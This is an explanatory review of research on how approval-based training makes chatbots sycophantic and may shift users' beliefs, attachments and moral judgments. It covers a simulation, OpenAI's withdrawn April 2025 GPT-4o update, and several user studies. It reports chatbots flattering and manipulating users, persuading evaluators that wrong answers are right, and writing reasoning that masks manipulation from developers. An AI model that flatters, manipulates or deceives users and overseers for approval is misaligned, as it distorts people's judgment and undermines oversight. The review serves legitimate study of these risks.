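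When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Still, a developer who checked it for a plan to manipulate people would usually have found expressions of concern instead.

The users were simulated because repeatedly deploying such models to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give similar ratings. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the claim that models learn to exploit real raters, but the raters in that study were mistaken about facts, and their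 preferences had not changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared a few months later in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

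The update combined several changes, one of which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor more agreeable replies. Other parts of the update, including changes to how ChatGPT remembers its users, may also have contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

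User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It withdrew the update within days. Russell had warned that A/B testing could select a harmful version of a system without anyone intending it.

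The episode is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a real chatbot more flattering. OpenAI's reports describe how the model behaved but don't measure what users wanted before and after, so the episode is not evidence that users' preferences changed.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers' impressions. The Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update, but this did not prevent the problem.

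In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to revise its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find hollow, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system more to gain from changing people's preferences, as it did in Alice's case.

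### How flattery affects people's judgment

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 percent of them that they were not at fault.

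Cheng and colleagues then measured how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a companion experiment, in which 804 people read about an invented dispute and imagined being the person in the wrong.

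The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore be rewarding the behavior that distorted the participants' judgment.

However, the conversation mainly changed what participants believed about one dispute, and Cheng and colleagues measured this change immediately afterward. Someone who thinks they did nothing wrong has no reason to apologize, even if they care about the friendship as much as ever. The higher ratings may also have been a response to the pleasant replies rather than to the change in judgment that followed.

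#### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, using software that summarized them without showing anyone the users' messages. They searched for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions that should express their own values.

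Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Typically, the user asked for confirmation of a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. The chatbot seldom made things up unprompted.

Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for these kinds of harm received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, which sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for these harms.

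In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this suggests that the incentive is present in real ratings, but not that training made Claude pursue it. The people who give ratings may not be typical, and users may like being told what to do for reasons they would endorse. Sharma and colleagues accept that their finding could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. They add that developers now also train models on examples written to fit a published specification or constitution, although human feedback remains central.

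The researchers found some users who, by their own account, had actually been harmed. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Others had adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them, and most still believed the theories. They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's values, but their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm and said so in the same conversation. It would have missed Alice, because she was content with her new diet.

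### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Several research teams in 2025 and 2026 tested whether chatbots change what people want by asking the same people before and after they used one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, while the least was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

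In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warmer versions became more attached. They reported more sadness at the end of conversations, and this grew over the month. At the end of the month, their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher than among people with the colder versions, after adjusting for initial answers. Among 1,506 others who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

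This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, and the effect appeared only with repeated use. The warmer versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health, which makes it less likely that people wanted more companionship because they had learned it was good for them. However, the study relied on what people said they wanted at the end, and nobody followed up to see how long the change lasted or whether they acted on it.

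The advantage of the warmer versions also depends on what a developer measures. They lead by 11 points for engagement on first impressions, but by about 7 on average over the whole month. A developer who measured how much people want to come back would reward attachment itself, even in people who had begun to enjoy the conversations less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23 percent of their participants. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person developed it.

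Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. When the researchers placed 100 existing models on the same scale, the typical model from 2025 was a little below that peak, and models had become more relationship-seeking each year.

#### Choosing a chatbot over a person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a 28-day ChatGPT trial run by OpenAI and MIT to study whom people want to confide in. The 981 participants talked to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. They could say yes to both.

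| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever the participant liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Every group in the trial used a chatbot, but the researchers assigned the topics at random, so the people given impersonal topics serve as a comparison. Confiding in ChatGPT changed whom people wanted to confide in, but discussing impersonal topics with it every day did not. This result calls for caution because fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the conditions for the final analysis, and people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

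Some of this shift may be what Russell calls preference update. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1 percent of the chatbot group would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of the stranger group. People who had wanted a human but got the chatbot came away with a much higher opinion of its emotional support. Like the woman who tastes durian for the first time, they had learned something about an option they had underrated.

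Participants may have learned that chatbots are good listeners, but this explains less well why fewer of them would choose a human after a month, because their friends had not become worse at listening. Participants may have answered as though they had to choose between a chatbot and a human, or they may have come to want something that people are less ready to give.

#### What constant agreement does to other relationships

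A three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) supports the last of these possibilities. The 1,364 American participants either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than for people with the neutral chatbot.

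They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them an average of 5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have raised their standard for everyone else, since they now felt almost as well understood by a machine that always took their side. The difference is small, and the researchers had labeled this measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

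If the finding holds up, it complicates the idea that an AI gains by making people easier to satisfy. These people became a little harder to satisfy, but in a way that hurt the chatbot's rivals. A system scored on its own ratings or use could benefit from that as much as from making people easier to satisfy.

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

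### A change in moral judgments that lasted two weeks

People's preferences about whom to confide in are fairly shallow compared with the values that Alice's assistant eroded. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to influence moral values, which are deeper. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

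The chatbot argued for leniency on acts that a person had rated above the middle of the scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned for a follow-up, the average rating of acts for which it had urged leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 after it and 6.8 two weeks later. For the 26 people it had urged to be stricter about at least one act, the average rating of such acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

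This is the longest-lasting change in anything like a value that these studies found, but the experiment was small, and the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer the same question twice. The average rating of the comparison acts would not reveal this drift, because falling high ratings and rising low ratings would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. An experiment in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be a better test.

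They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because people rated the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice an argument and still like the person making it. The equal ratings also show that the chatbot earned no extra approval by changing people's moral judgments, so training on approval would not have reinforced that behavior here.

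### What a rating measures

Training on ratings relies on the assumption that ratings reveal what people want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset. The 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI replies, such as accuracy, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same question.

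Features that the survey did not mention, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven qualities. People who said they cared most about a quality did not give higher ratings to replies that scored well on its text-based measure, but they did favor models that other participants saw as strong in that quality. Chen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that people misreport their priorities. People may judge accuracy or helpfulness by an overall impression that simple measures of the text do not capture.

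More concrete requests were a better guide to how participants rated replies. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

These results show why a rise in ratings is hard to interpret, although PRISM was not designed to detect changes in people. If Alice's ratings went up over six months, her assistant might have changed her priorities, or it might have started writing longer replies. To tell which, a developer would need to estimate how much weight she gives to different features of a reply, both in January and in June. Chen and colleagues found that people have stable differences in these weights, but that a typical participant's six conversations were too few to estimate them well even once.

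#### Why more observation may not help

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases no amount of data would solve this problem. Suppose an assistant's recipes suit Alice on 40 percent of days. She recognizes every success, but the assistant's cheerful tone makes her count half of the failures as successes too. To her, the recipes seem to work on 40 + 30 = 70 percent of days. Another user, who judges accurately and whose recipes suit her on 70 percent of days, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. An observer who saw only those choices could only guess which user was which.

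The proof assumes a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad results more the surer they already are. An observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased person will abandon it while a sufficiently biased person will keep choosing it. This works in a mathematical model, but an assistant that used the test on Alice would have to give her bad recipes on purpose, which would be at odds with protecting her.

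#### Learning from each user separately

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop averaging everyone's ratings. If 60 percent of people like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will serve the minority badly. Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation among the risks of personalization, but thinks developers can manage them by setting safety limits that apply to everyone.

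The experiment with 2 percent susceptible users shows how hard it could be to enforce such limits. That chatbot could behave well with nearly everyone and badly with a few because it adapted to each user. The benefits of adapting to each user may also be modest. In the PRISM data, information about an individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all the participants together improved them by 1.11. More data on each person might increase the benefit, but would presumably also make their weaknesses easier to learn.

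Kirk and colleagues found that letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most of the outcomes they measured. But their chatbot did not learn from each person's ratings, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

### Whether the approval rewards the change

The studies differ both in what changed and in why the chatbot behaved as it did.

| Study | What changed | Why the chatbot behaved that way |
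|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | What simulated users did, in the advice setting | Training on simulated approval |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | The chatbot, which became more flattering | Training that included user ratings, in OpenAI's view |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgments about a conflict and willingness to repair it | The researchers made it sycophantic |
| Sharma and colleagues | Some users' beliefs and actions | Claude's ordinary training; the study did not test the role of ratings |
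| Kirk and colleagues | The wish for AI companionship | The researchers adjusted its warmth |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Whom people would choose to confide in | ChatGPT's ordinary training; the study did not test the role of ratings |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Where people seek advice, and satisfaction with others | The researchers instructed it to agree |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | The researchers instructed it to persuade |

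The simulation is the only evidence that directly shows training on approval producing a chatbot that changes its users' behaviour, and those users were language models. The evidence from real people covers each step separately. Training on approval probably made GPT-4o more flattering, and other experiments found that flattery or warmth can change what people want. It is reasonable to conclude from these findings that training on approval can change what people want.

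That conclusion is weaker than the claim that chatbots have an incentive to change people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants could have given the better ratings simply because agreement is pleasant. If so, any later change in what they wanted would be a side effect, like the loss of trust caused by a myopic recommender's clickbait. Training would reward the change itself only if people gave higher scores *because* they had changed. None of the studies of real users tested this directly, and some results suggest the opposite. Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted the warm chatbots more as the month went on, but found them less engaging.

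Companies also use measures other than thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI said in 2025 that its A/B tests look at usage patterns too. If such a test ran for long enough, it would favor a version of ChatGPT that made people want to come back, whether or not they enjoyed using it.
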